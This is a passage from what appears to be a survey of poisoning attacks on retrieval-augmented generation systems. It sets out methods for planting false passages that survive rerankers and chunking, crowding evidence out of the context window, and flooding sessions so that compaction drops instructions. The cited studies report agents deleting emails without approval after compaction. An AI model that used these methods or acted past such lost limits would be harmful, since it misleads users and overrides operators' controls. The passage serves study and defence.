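The first factor is the chance that the retriever includes the text among its candidates, and the second is the chance that the reranker keeps it in the final top-k. As before, *a* is the chance that the reader adopts the claim.

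### Adding a reranker

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested existing attacks with and without a reranker, using 500 questions from each of three data sets and planting five texts per question. In the fuller pipeline, Contriever fetched 100 candidates, a reranker chose five, and the reader wrote the answer. An attack counted as successful if the first sentence of the reply contained the false answer. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as the reader and two different rerankers.

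| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AS (fixed template) | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK (rewritten template) | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Order to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

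Most of the drop in success happens before the reader receives anything. Black-box PoisonedRAG filled an average of 4.6 of the five slots without a reranker and 1.2 with MiniLM. CorruptRAG-AS fell from 4.7 slots to fewer than 0.1. Its remaining 3.0% success rate probably doesn't come from the attack, since planted instructions scored 2.4% while almost never reaching the reader. The reader evidently gives the attacker's answer sometimes without seeing any planted text.

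The reranker also raised the share of correct answers under CorruptRAG-AS from 4.2% to 36.6%, close to the 37.4% that the same system reached with no attack.

### Why a pasted-in question stops helping

Pasting a question at the front of a false passage moves the passage's embedding towards the user's question, even if the pasted question and the passage fit together badly. A reranker processes the user's question and the passage together, so its score can depend on whether the passage answers the question or only repeats it. Yang and colleagues argue that joint processing also exposes the break in meaning between the pasted question and the paragraph it was joined to.

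The table supports the idea that pasting in the question helps less when there is a reranker. Without one, black-box PoisonedRAG scores 36 percentage points higher than the false passage without the question. With MiniLM, it scores only 7 points higher. CorruptRAG-AK, which uses a language model to rewrite a fixed template into connected prose, also survives much better than the template itself.

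But the experiment changes three things at once. The researchers add a reranker, append the target question to every candidate passage before scoring, and train the reranker on 1,000 further questions from the same data set. Appending the question to every passage removes any advantage an attacker gets from pasting it in. The training uses correct passages as good examples and ten other retrieved passages per question as bad ones, which teaches the reranker to separate passages that answer a question from passages that are only on its subject. It may also teach the reranker what correct passages in that corpus look like, which could lower the score of a template about outdated information because it doesn't resemble Wikipedia text.

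The reported results don't show how much each change contributes. Joint reading is unlikely to be the only cause, because some of the language models that graded relevance in earlier experiments also processed the question and passage together, yet gave top scores to irrelevant passages with the question inserted. An organization that installs a ready-made reranker gets joint reading but not the other two measures.

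The choice of retriever also matters, because a reranker can only choose among the passages the retriever supplies. When the researchers replaced Contriever with ANCE, the MiniLM reranker still held CorruptRAG-AS to a success rate of 10% on Natural Questions and 3% on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, however, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded for 46% of the questions and planted orders succeeded for 64%, compared with about 10% for each with Contriever.

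Qian measured a much smaller effect on SilentRetrieval, which alters a genuine high-ranking passage. A MiniLM reranker reduced the share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and lowered the success rate by 10.7 points. Two larger rerankers reduced that share to between 68% and 69%. Combining the MiniLM reranker with hybrid retrieval, which uses keyword scores alongside embeddings, reduced the share to 67.3% and the success rate to 41.5%, compared with a success rate of 57.5% with neither. The smaller effect is consistent with rerankers mainly penalising crude construction, since SilentRetrieval's text contains no pasted question.

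### Writing for the reranker

If a reranker gives high scores to passages that answer the question directly, an attacker can write such a passage. P2A, the weaker of two attacks that Yang and colleagues propose, needs no access to the system. It keeps PoisonedRAG's structure of a question followed by a false paragraph, but has GPT-4o write a paragraph that opens with the false answer, reads like an encyclopedia entry, gives some supporting detail and stays on topic. A good passage from an honest source has the same qualities, so they are hard to penalise.

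P3A adds a second stage that requires the reranker's parameters. This stage finds the positions in the text where changing a character would most affect the reranker's score, then searches for a small set of changes that raises the score. It leaves the part that states the false answer unchanged. On Natural Questions, the search altered about five characters per text, or 1.3%. The paper describes the results as natural and readable, but its example contains stray symbols and misspelled words that a human editor would notice.

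| Data set | PoisonedRAG, black-box | P2A | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| HotpotQA | 35.0% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| MS-MARCO | 24.4% | 40.6% | 53.0% |

All of these figures come from tests with the MiniLM reranker and Llama 3 8B. Most of the improvement over PoisonedRAG comes from the writing, and on HotpotQA the character changes add nothing. With one planted text instead of five, P3A still succeeded on 58.6% of the Natural Questions items and 31.6% of the MS-MARCO items.

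P3A's character changes seem to help only against the reranker they were tuned on. On MS-MARCO, texts tuned on ELECTRA succeeded for 39.4% of the questions when the system used MiniLM, while P2A, which has no tuning, reached 40.6%. Texts tuned on MiniLM succeeded for 51.4% when the system used ELECTRA, compared with 51.2% for P2A. On HotpotQA, the transferred texts did slightly worse than P2A in both directions. The paper credits P3A with strong transferability because a text tuned on one reranker still does well against the other, but this is probably because the well-written paragraph works on both rerankers without the character changes. The failure of the character changes to transfer agrees with the earlier finding that texts optimised for one retriever rarely work on another.

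Pipeline settings also affect how much a reranker helps. When Contriever passed on 40 candidates instead of 100, P2A's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 63.0% to 76.4%, because the reranker had fewer genuine passages to put ahead of the planted ones. P3A's rate changed less, from 72.2% to 76.0%. Replacing Contriever with keyword search (BM25) cut P2A's success rate to 40.8% and P3A's to 48.6%.

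Passing only the best passage to the reader helped against P2A but left the reader with nothing to compare that passage with. The reported F1 implies that the passage was a P2A text for about 43% of the Natural Questions items, and the attack succeeded for 40.2%, so the reader repeated the planted answer nearly every time it received a planted text.

### Cutting a planted document into chunks

Chunking affects a planted document only if the document is longer than a chunk. Suppose someone posts a 1,200-token article about laptop returns, with the customer's question in the first paragraph and the false 90-day limit in the last. A shop that uses 400-token chunks will store it as three chunks. The first matches the question well but doesn't contain the false limit, while the third contains the limit but may rank too low for the retriever to fetch it. For the attack to work, the same chunk has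 to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, propose a measure of how much a document's match with the question survives this cutting. They call it the signal retention rate:

$$\text{SRR}(\phi, D, q) = \frac{\max_{c \,\in\, \phi(D)} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Here *φ* is the chunking method, *φ*(*D*) is the set of chunks it produces from document *D*, and *s* is the similarity to question *q*. The measure compares the best-matching chunk with the whole document. If a planted article scores 0.86 as a whole and its best chunk scores 0.43, the rate is 0.5. In the laptop example, that chunk would score well below the 0.70 it has to beat.

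With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG documents had a median rate of 0.319 on Natural Questions. Two other attacks had medians of 0.297 and 0.343. The researchers estimated that a chunk needs a rate of about 0.70 to survive reranking, and every document from the three attacks fell below that.

The measure covers only the first of the two conditions. A chunk containing only the question would have a very high retention rate but would give the reader no false answer to repeat.

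### The length of the tested documents

The chunk sizes in this study are 128, 256 and 512 characters, not tokens. English prose has about six characters per word, counting spaces, so the largest chunks hold roughly 85 words and the smallest about 20. Working systems usually use chunks of a few hundred tokens, which are considerably longer.

An original PoisonedRAG text consists of a question followed by a false passage of about 30 words, roughly 250 characters in total. It would fit into one 512-character chunk, which would give it a retention rate of exactly 1. The study doesn't state how long its documents were, but it reports that the median retention rate fell by 0.387 to 0.394 between the largest and smallest chunks, which puts PoisonedRAG at about 0.71 for 512 characters. Most of the tested documents must therefore have been longer than 512 characters, or at least twice the length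 of the originals.

Even the figure for 128-character chunks is hard to reconcile with the original attack. A typical question in Natural Questions is about 50 characters long, so the first chunk would contain the whole question and the start of the false passage. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question alone, the retriever returned every one. A chunk made up largely of the question should match it about as well as the full document does, or better. The tested documents therefore probably differed from the originals in more than length.

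The finding is better evidence about long planted documents than about PoisonedRAG as published. *Confundo* (2026) also criticizes earlier experiments for using documents so short that chunking was irrelevant. This describes the tests accurately, but an attacker who can add a new page can also keep it short. Chunking is a bigger obstacle to someone who has to hide a claim inside a long article, or who edits an existing page and can't control where the system splits it.

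### An attack built for chunks

Nie and colleagues also present an attack that allows for cutting, called Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP). A language model drafts a document made of several passages, each of which names the subject, answers the question and supports the false claim by itself. Wherever the system cuts, at least one chunk should then be complete. The attack next replaces words to increase a combined score, averaged over different ways of cutting:

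$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\lambda_1 L_{\text{ret}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rerank}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{coh}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{boundary}}\big]$$

The first two terms are the chunk's scores from a retriever and a reranker. The third rewards text that stays close to the question throughout. The fourth, which is subtracted, measures how much a chunk's score changes when its boundaries shift slightly. The weights *λ* set the balance between the terms. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's chunk size, but the main version of the attack requires public models of the same type as the target's reranker.

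The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader. Joint-GCG is an earlier attack that optimises a text against the retriever and the reader together.

| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking added |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The last column introduces chunking and reranking together, so these numbers don't show how much of the fall from 88.2% to 13.3% comes from chunking. The reranker study found a fall to 34.8% without any chunking. But the two studies used different readers, retrievers and rerankers, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to chunking.

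CRCP succeeded less often with smaller chunks. Its success rate was roughly 80% to 86% at 128 characters when the system embedded each chunk separately. It was 70% to 77% with late chunking, in which the system processes the whole document before deriving each chunk's embedding. Late chunking mixes information from the rest of the document into each embedding, which weakens the match between a query and a chunk written to stand alone.

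Some of the paper's results contradict each other. The text reports that removing the coherence term lowers the attack's success rate by 19 points, but the table shows a fall from 92.2% to 43.4%. Cutting the reranker term to a quarter of its normal weight lowers the success rate to 45.3%, yet removing the term leaves it at 55.8%. CRCP is reasonable evidence that an attacker can design for chunking and reranking, but its 92% figure deserves less confidence until another group repeats the experiment.

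### Adding correct passages

In the standard benchmarks, the genuine passages that remain beside a planted text often don't contain the right answer. The RSB benchmark, which also covers seven defences, tests what happens when those passages do contain it. It uses five question-answering data sets and two enlarged versions of each. For every target question, Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts to the medium version and 30 to the large one. All three versions of a data set use the same 100 questions. By default, Contriever fetches five texts and GPT-4o-mini answers.

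The table gives the attack success rate on Natural Questions and, after the comma, the average number of planted texts among the five that the reader received.

| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62%, 4.8 texts | 11%, 2.4 texts | 3%, 1.0 text |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64%, 4.8 texts | 15%, 2.7 texts | 5%, 1.2 texts |
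| CorruptRAG-AS | 89%, 4.3 texts | 14%, 0.4 texts | 0%, 0 texts |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88%, 4.8 texts | 50%, 2.0 texts | 20%, 0.9 texts |

With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AS have similar success rates for different reasons. CorruptRAG-AS text now rarely reaches the reader. PoisonedRAG text still fills almost half of the slots, but the reader also receives correct passages and usually answers from them. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, by contrast, two planted texts among five produced a success rate of 76%. The studies use different readers and scoring, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. A planted text is much less effective beside passages that contradict it than beside passages that don't address the answer.

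CorruptRAG-AK took slightly fewer slots than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often. This is expected, since its text is written to discredit the passages beside it. On MS-MARCO, it still succeeded on 66% of the questions when five correct texts were added and on 44% when 30 were added.

The way the researchers made the correct texts limits what the experiment says about ordinary corpora. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and each one starts with the exact target question, just as a PoisonedRAG text does. If the retriever can't distinguish correct texts from planted ones, and together they outrank everything else, the expected number of planted texts in the top-k is

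$$k \cdot \frac{N}{N+m}$$

for *N* planted and *m* correct texts. With *k* and *N* both equal to 5, this gives 2.5 when *m* is 5 and 0.7 when *m* is 30. The observed averages for black-box PoisonedRAG were 2.4 and 1.0. The retriever was therefore dividing the slots roughly in proportion to numbers, and an attacker who planted 30 texts against 30 correct ones could expect to fill about half of them again.

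A help page that lists common questions with their answers has much the same form as this arrangement, but a shop can write one only for questions it foresees. The six passages in the laptop example are a milder case, because all agree with the 30-day rule but none starts with the customer's words.

Success rates also understate the remaining harm, because an attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen answer can still prevent the system from giving the right one. On the medium Natural Questions corpus, black-box PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for only 11% of the questions, but the share answered correctly fell from 98% without an attack to 65%. On the medium MS-MARCO corpus, the success rate was 30% and accuracy fell from 97% to 34%.

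Fetching more passages didn't help most attacks on the enlarged corpora. A larger top-k brought in correct texts along with more of the planted ones. Only the two CorruptRAG attacks on the medium version succeeded more often as the number of passages increased.

### Systems that check or skip retrieval

Zou and colleagues tested two systems that assess fetched passages before using them, Self-RAG and Corrective RAG. Self-RAG uses a reader trained to fetch text only when needed and to criticise its own drafts. Corrective RAG uses a small model to grade the passages for qualities such as relevance to the question. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 77% of the Natural Questions items with Self-RAG and 78% with Corrective RAG, compared with 97% in the basic system. Planted passages are false but relevant to the question, which is probably why the grading doesn't help more.

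FLARE, another design, first has the language model answer from what it learned in training, and searches only if the model assigns its answer a low probability. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks lost much of their effect on FLARE, since planted text can't influence an answer if the system never fetches it. This protects answers about well-known facts, but it would do little for questions about a shop's returns policy, which the model is unlikely to have learned.

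The same benchmark includes a simulated conversation in which the system uses earlier turns to rewrite each question before searching. Attacks became less effective there too, which the researchers attribute to the rewriting. The planted texts target the original question, but the retriever receives the rewritten one.

### Why the same attack scores 97% in one paper and 62% in another

Even without a reranker or added passages, published success rates for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions vary widely.

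| Study | Reader | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | the false answer appears anywhere in the reply | 97% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o | the reply matches the false answer | 88.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | the false answer appears in the first sentence | 72.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues (RSB) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini judges that the reply gives the false answer | 62% |

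The gap between the first row and the last must arise after retrieval, in how convincing the texts are, how the reader model treats them or how the researchers count successes. In both studies, planted texts filled an average of 4.8 of the five slots. RSB ranks by cosine similarity and the original study by dot product, but the original attack reached 99% when tested with cosine.

The largest measured cause is the choice of model to write the false passages. The original study used GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues ran the same code with GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a working passage even after the maximum number of attempts. When they switched to GPT-4 and changed nothing else, the success rate rose from 62% to 79%. With GPT-4.1, it reached 84%.

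RSB used the weaker writer, GPT-4o-mini, partly for its price. It estimated that the attack on Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4, and the benchmark has 15 data sets. But $390 for 100 target questions is about $4 per question, which is little to an attacker who cares about a single answer. RSB's 62% therefore understates what a modestly funded attacker could do in the same pipeline.

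The reader matters less in this comparison. With GPT-4 as both writer and reader, RSB's success rate was 80%, only a point higher than with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The original study also tested GPT-4 in both roles and reported 97% by string matching, or 92% when its researchers judged the answers by hand. The matching rule thus accounts for about five points. Another 12 remain, and several smaller differences could contribute to them:

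- RSB drew its own questions and false answers, and dropped any question for which the system already gave the false answer without an attack.
- Its instructions tell the reader to give only a short final answer, which leaves less room to mention the false answer in passing.
- A language model judged its replies, and such a judge can disagree with a person.

PaLM 2 itself is no longer available, so nobody can now repeat the original default experiment exactly.

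String matching is least reliable when a reply contains both the attacker's answer and the correct one. In the study of chunking, black-box PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 88.2% with GPT-4o, while 32.6% of the replies contained the correct answer. Those shares total 121%, so at least a fifth of the replies must have contained both. Some of these may have endorsed the false answer, and others may have mentioned it but endorsed the correct one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separate replies that merely mention the attacker's answer from replies that endorse it, and show that the choice of criterion can change which defence performs best.

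Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the questions, the reader and the scoring stay the same. The fall from 72.6% to 34.8% with a reranker is therefore more informative than the difference between 97% and 62%. But a single study can still compare attacks on uneven terms. Lu and colleagues gave every attack one planted text per question, but acknowledge that they did not equalise the length of the texts or the number of times each attack could call a language model.

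## Filling the context window so that evidence is pushed out

A passage can rank in the top-k and still never reach the model, because the retrieved text has to fit within a token limit. An attacker can exploit that limit without planting anything false, since the harm comes from the combination of documents and the rules for packing them. Palanisamy and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to detect because each document may look harmless and relevant on its own.

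An attacker can push evidence out of the context window by planting many passages, planting long ones, or adding so much text that the system cuts or summarises what came earlier. The attacker can also leave the evidence in place and surround it with distracting text. Each method uses up a different resource, and the strength of the evidence that these methods work varies a good deal.

| What the attacker adds | What it uses up | Kind of evidence |
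|---|---|---|
| Many passages | places in the top-k | measured attacks |
| Long passages | tokens in the packing budget | reasoning from packing rules, and studies of lost evidence with no attacker |
| Bulk text in a long session | room for the session's history | one measured attack with an unclear result, and studies with no attacker |
| Distracting passages | the model's ability to find and use the evidence | mostly studies with no attacker |

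### Taking the top-k slots

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far planted documents crowd out relevant ones. The researchers planted five documents for each of 623 queries from SciFact and NFCorpus, two collections of scientific and medical documents. Each planted document contained the query followed by text from a prompt-injection benchmark, used only as filler. They tested one query at a time, and the retriever returned ten documents for each.

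| Collection and retriever | Ranking quality (nDCG), before and after | Queries with a relevant document in the top ten, before and after | Planted documents in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, keyword search | 0.66, 0.26 | 80%, 74% | 5.0 |
| SciFact, hybrid | 0.47, 0.18 | 66%, 55% | 5.0 |
| NFCorpus, keyword search | 0.31, 0.18 | 68%, 62% | 4.3 |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.27, 0.16 | 62%, 55% | 4.2 |

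Ranking quality, measured by nDCG, falls much further than the share of queries that keep a relevant document in the top ten. In nDCG, a relevant document at rank *r* gets a credit of 1/log₂(*r* + 1). If five planted documents push a query's only relevant document from first place to sixth, the query's score drops from 1 to 0.36, although the document is still in the top ten.

The effect therefore depends on *k*, the number of documents the system passes to its reader. If it passes only five, the reader would often get nothing but planted text, because a document containing the whole query tends to rank above everything else. With all ten, the reader would usually still get the evidence it had before.

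The attacker doesn't need to know the whole query. Sung and colleagues also planted documents containing only a few randomly chosen words from each of 162 longer SciFact queries. At least one of the five documents reached the top ten for 40% of the queries when two words were used, and for 90% when four were used.

Planted documents can also crowd out evidence for queries they weren't written for. When the researchers planted five documents for every query in the same corpus, keyword search on SciFact gave 6.2 of the ten slots to planted text, and only 55% of queries kept a relevant document. But planted text then made up 22% of the corpus, far more than an outsider could add to most real corpora.

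A single upload can also take several slots. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) points out that chunk size and chunk overlap affect whether planted content appears repeatedly in the index. If the shop's system splits a long page about returning telephones into overlapping chunks, several of them might rank above the laptop policy.

Sung and colleagues generated no answers, so their experiment doesn't show how many would have been wrong. *MIRAGE* (2025), a study of poisoning by attackers who don't know the question in advance, measured the effect on answers. With *k* fixed at 5, increasing the number of planted documents from one to five raised the success rate on biomedical questions from 78% to 90% for attacks on single facts, and from 47% to 54% for attacks on whole documents. In the InceptionRAG experiments, a single pair of planted passages succeeded for more than 91% of Natural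 Questions items, but extra copies made more difference on MS-MARCO.

When the planted text is persuasive enough, filling the other slots adds only a little. But both of these attacks plant false passages, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from losing evidence and how much from reading a falsehood.

### Using up the token budget

Suppose the attacker plants two passages of 900 tokens each, and both score above 0.84 for the laptop question. The retriever returns these two and the three best legitimate passages, for a total of 3,000 tokens, but the budget is 2,000. The planted passages come first and take 1,800 tokens. The remaining 200 tokens can't fit a legitimate 400-token passage unless the system splits it.

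More generally, suppose *x* planted passages with a total length of *L* tokens rank first, and each legitimate passage has ℓ tokens. If *L* is within the budget *B*, the number of whole legitimate passages that reach the reader is

$$n = \min\left(k-x,\; \left\lfloor \frac{B-L}{\ell} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The first term is the number of free slots, and the second is the number of passages that fit into the remaining tokens, rounded down. Two planted passages of 400 tokens each would leave room for three legitimate ones, while two of 900 tokens each would leave room for none. At 400 tokens each, an attacker would need five planted passages to exclude every legitimate one.

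The outcome also depends on the packing rule:

| Packing rule | Planted text the reader receives | Legitimate text the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| First fit: skip any passage that is too long and try the next | 1,800 tokens | none |
| Stop at the first passage that doesn't fit | 1,800 tokens | none |
| Join all passages and cut at the end | 1,800 tokens | the first 200 tokens of the best passage |
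| At most one passage per source | 900 tokens | two whole passages |
| At most 400 tokens per passage | 800 tokens | three whole passages |

First fit and stopping early give the same result here. If one legitimate passage were only 150 tokens long, however, first fit would include it, while a system that stops early would never reach it. Cutting at the end helps only if the best passage states the 30-day limit in its first half.

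The one-passage-per-source result assumes that the planted passages share a source and the legitimate ones don't. An attacker with two accounts could get around the limit. If the system treats the shop's whole website as one source, the limit would cut the legitimate evidence to a single passage. Capping the length of each passage avoids both problems, but it could cut the answer out of a long legitimate page.

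*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes a packing rule of this kind, used in an experiment on how AI agents store information. The packer adds whole passages in order up to 5,000 tokens and stops at the first that doesn't fit. If the top passage is too long, the packer keeps its first 5,000 tokens. An attacker could in principle fill the whole budget with one very long passage if it ranked first, though a first-fit packer, which skips passages that don't fit, would leave it out.

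Length is harder to exploit in systems that split documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens. A 900-token text would become several chunks, and each would have to rank high enough to be retrieved. The attack is more plausible where a system stores whole documents, adds the surrounding page to each matching chunk, or pastes complete web pages and tool results into the prompt. Even then, the long text has to rank well, and embedding models tend to give higher scores to short, focused texts.

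#### Evidence from packing without an attacker

Palanisamy and colleagues list long documents and first-fit packing among the features attackers can exploit, but report no measurements. The best evidence that packing matters comes from studies that involve no attack.

In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) checked whether the correct answer still appeared in the text after packing. The main test used 500 HotpotQA questions, a small reader and a budget of 160 tokens. Packing lost the answer in 27% of the cases where the retriever had found every document needed. The reader gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when the packed text contained it and 11% when it didn't.

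Some of the 27% aren't real losses, because the packed text contained the answer in other words. The budget was also very small, less than half of one passage in the laptop example. The experiment is good evidence that finding the right document doesn't guarantee that the answer reaches the reader, but 27% is not an estimate of the loss rate in systems with thousands of tokens to spare.

Bala also gave several packers the same candidate text and the same budget:

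| Packing method | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Compress the text by removing less important words | 23% |
| Add snippets in order of relevance | 31% |
| Add relevant snippets while avoiding repetition | 31% |
| Balance relevance, coverage of the question and variety of sources | 36% |

Many systems pack the context window in order of relevance, which would also help an attacker who can write several highly ranked texts. A packer that rewards variety might limit the damage from near-identical texts, but Bala didn't test it on planted texts.

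Larger token budgets don't remove the problem. In *CoRA-Bench*, Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues (2026) cut much longer inputs to 32,000 tokens before passing them to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On questions about past conversations, accuracy was 25% when they kept only the beginning and end of the input and 71% when a retriever chose the text. On financial documents, keeping the beginning and end gave 79%, compared with 69% for the retriever. A rule that doesn't depend on the question works well only when the text it keeps happens to contain the evidence.

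These studies show that losing evidence makes answers worse. It is reasonable to infer from the packing rules that an outsider could cause this loss by planting long texts, but the inference needs a direct test.

### Do the oldest tokens drop out first?

Explanations of flooding often say that a full context window drops its oldest tokens first. *Context window overflow*, a post on the AWS security blog, describes the window as a "first in, first out (FIFO) ring buffer" in which each new token displaces the oldest. If all models worked this way, an attacker could supply enough text to push out the developer's instructions, which usually come first.

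This is wrong as a general description of language models. A model processes the sequence it receives, and the surrounding software decides what to send. Many interfaces reject an oversized request with an error, which AWS mentions as a possibility in the same post. Flooding such an interface can stop the assistant from answering, but it doesn't silently remove the instructions. Other applications drop old messages, keep only the beginning and the end, or replace older text with a summary.

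AWS's examples are weak evidence that the context window works like a ring buffer. In one, a prompt contains a long series of unrelated error messages followed by a false statement about an Amazon product, and the model repeats the statement. A model can do that even when its window isn't full, and the post doesn't name the model or give its window size. In another, a flooded model produces a table of supposed users, including John Doe and Jane Smith, but it could easily have made them up.

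Some applications discard the oldest text. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested a component of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building AI agents, that keeps only the most recent messages. The component dropped an early message containing a rule, and the agent then broke that rule in all 20 runs. Chen also compared four ways of shortening a session. Agents broke an early rule in 38% of sessions when the software kept only recent text, 36% with hierarchical summaries and 26% with an ordinary summary. They never broke it when the software kept the oldest turn along with the recent ones.

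An attacker who wants to flood a context window needs to know how the application handles overflow, because the same text could cause an error in one product and push an instruction out of the window in another.

### Summarising instructions away

Software for long-running agents often uses compaction, in which a model summarises the session so far and the agent continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the session fills 90% to 95% of the window.

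Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds, and a manager tells it at the start of a session to ask before refunding any purchase older than 30 days. The assistant then reads a long complaint thread, and the software compacts the session into a summary. If the summary lists the open refunds but omits the manager's instruction, the assistant may refund the attacker's two-month-old laptop without asking.

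Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, observed this kind of failure without an attacker. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without approval. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary produced by compaction had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

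The compaction methods Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average across chat, tool-use and research sessions. In the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens but fell as the histories grew towards 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. This suggests that an attacker could make an instruction less likely to survive compaction by adding text, although the researchers lengthened the histories with ordinary conversations.

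Stronger models have the same weakness. Salle and colleagues gave recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The agents could recover most other information by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the session.

Chen tested flooding directly. Seven models worked on nine tasks in which an early message set a rule and a later request would break it:

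| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 0% |
| Compaction, no attacker | 30% |
| Compaction with the attacker's bulk text added | 26% |
| Compaction with a planted instruction to omit the rule | 28% |

The bulk text did no more damage than compaction alone. This may be because Chen's test compacted every session anyway, whereas in a working system the attacker's text could trigger compaction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that compaction can erase a rule, but weak evidence that flooding makes this more likely. Results for individual models are also inconclusive. Violations rose from 4% to 19% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell from 19% to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each percentage comes from 27 sessions, so the changes are only four and five sessions.

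Whether the rule survived compaction made a much clearer difference. Agents broke it in none of the 90 sessions where a judge model found it in the compacted text, and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Rules in the developer's system message were safe when the software protected that message from compaction.

These studies measure the loss of instructions rather than evidence. Flooding a session is probably a greater threat to instructions than to facts in the corpus, because an assistant that loses the returns policy can search for it again, but a condition that a manager spoke or typed may not exist anywhere else.

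### Surrounding the evidence with distracting text

Evidence that reaches the model can still have too little effect on the answer. Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models used a relevant document best when it was at the beginning or end of the input. If this effect were still large in current models, an attacker could reduce a true passage's influence by planting others that shift it towards the middle.

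Recent results are mixed. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) repeats a version of the test with 20 documents and 40 questions. The model answered 52.5% correctly when the relevant document came first and 32.5% to 40% when it was elsewhere, a difference of five to eight questions on one model. Changing the number of documents while keeping the relevant one first had less effect.

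Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models on school maths problems placed among other text. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash answered 96% correctly when the problem it had to solve was at the end and 8% when it was in the middle. With the problem in the middle, three of four newer models stayed within six points of their scores for the end position, and the fourth lost 32 points. When the filler was unanswered questions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested.

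This experiment moves the question rather than the evidence. A typical RAG system puts the customer's question in a fixed place, so these drops shouldn't carry over directly. But when the question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems. The models were often solving the wrong problem, which suggests that similar text is more dangerous than text that is merely long.

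Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied evidence in a more realistic setting. They measured how distracting a passage without the answer is by asking a model to answer from that passage alone or decline:

$$\text{distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{the model declines} \mid \text{question, passage})$$

A passage about returning telephones would score high if it often led the model to state a limit for laptops. The researchers called a passage a hard distractor if its score was above 0.8.

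A small Qwen model given one relevant passage and four weak distractors answered 79% to 83% of questions correctly, depending on where the relevant passage was. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy more than moving the relevant passage did. The drop was about six points on average, and somewhat larger when the hard distractor came last.

When a real retriever fetched the passages, their order hardly mattered. Arranging five passages to suit the positions the model uses best worked no better than shuffling them. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a good retriever ranks both relevant and distracting passages highly, so the best positions help both equally. With embedding-based retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages, even though nobody had planted any. An attacker who adds another may be making an existing problem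 worse.

The success of a persuasive false passage also seems to depend little on its position. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants one passage disguised as a correction. With a Mistral model, the attack succeeded between 93% and 95% of the time at all five positions, and between 87% and 93% of the time as the researchers added clean passages. They always put the planted passage in the context, so the test didn't measure whether it would be retrieved, but it is evidence that such an attack doesn't need to push accurate passages out of the context.

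Dilution can also work against an attacker. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), which combines planted passages with an injected instruction, finds that retrieving more passages (a larger *k*) changes the mixture of planted and clean text. This doesn't always lower the success rate, because extra clean text helps only if the model gives it some weight, and some models already follow the attack almost every time.

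### Making answers slow and expensive

Planted text can also use up computing time. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and the operator pays for that text while the customer waits for it. In OverThink, an attack from 2025, the attacker plants unrelated puzzles in text that a system is likely to fetch. The model generates more intermediate text to solve them, though its final answer can still be correct.

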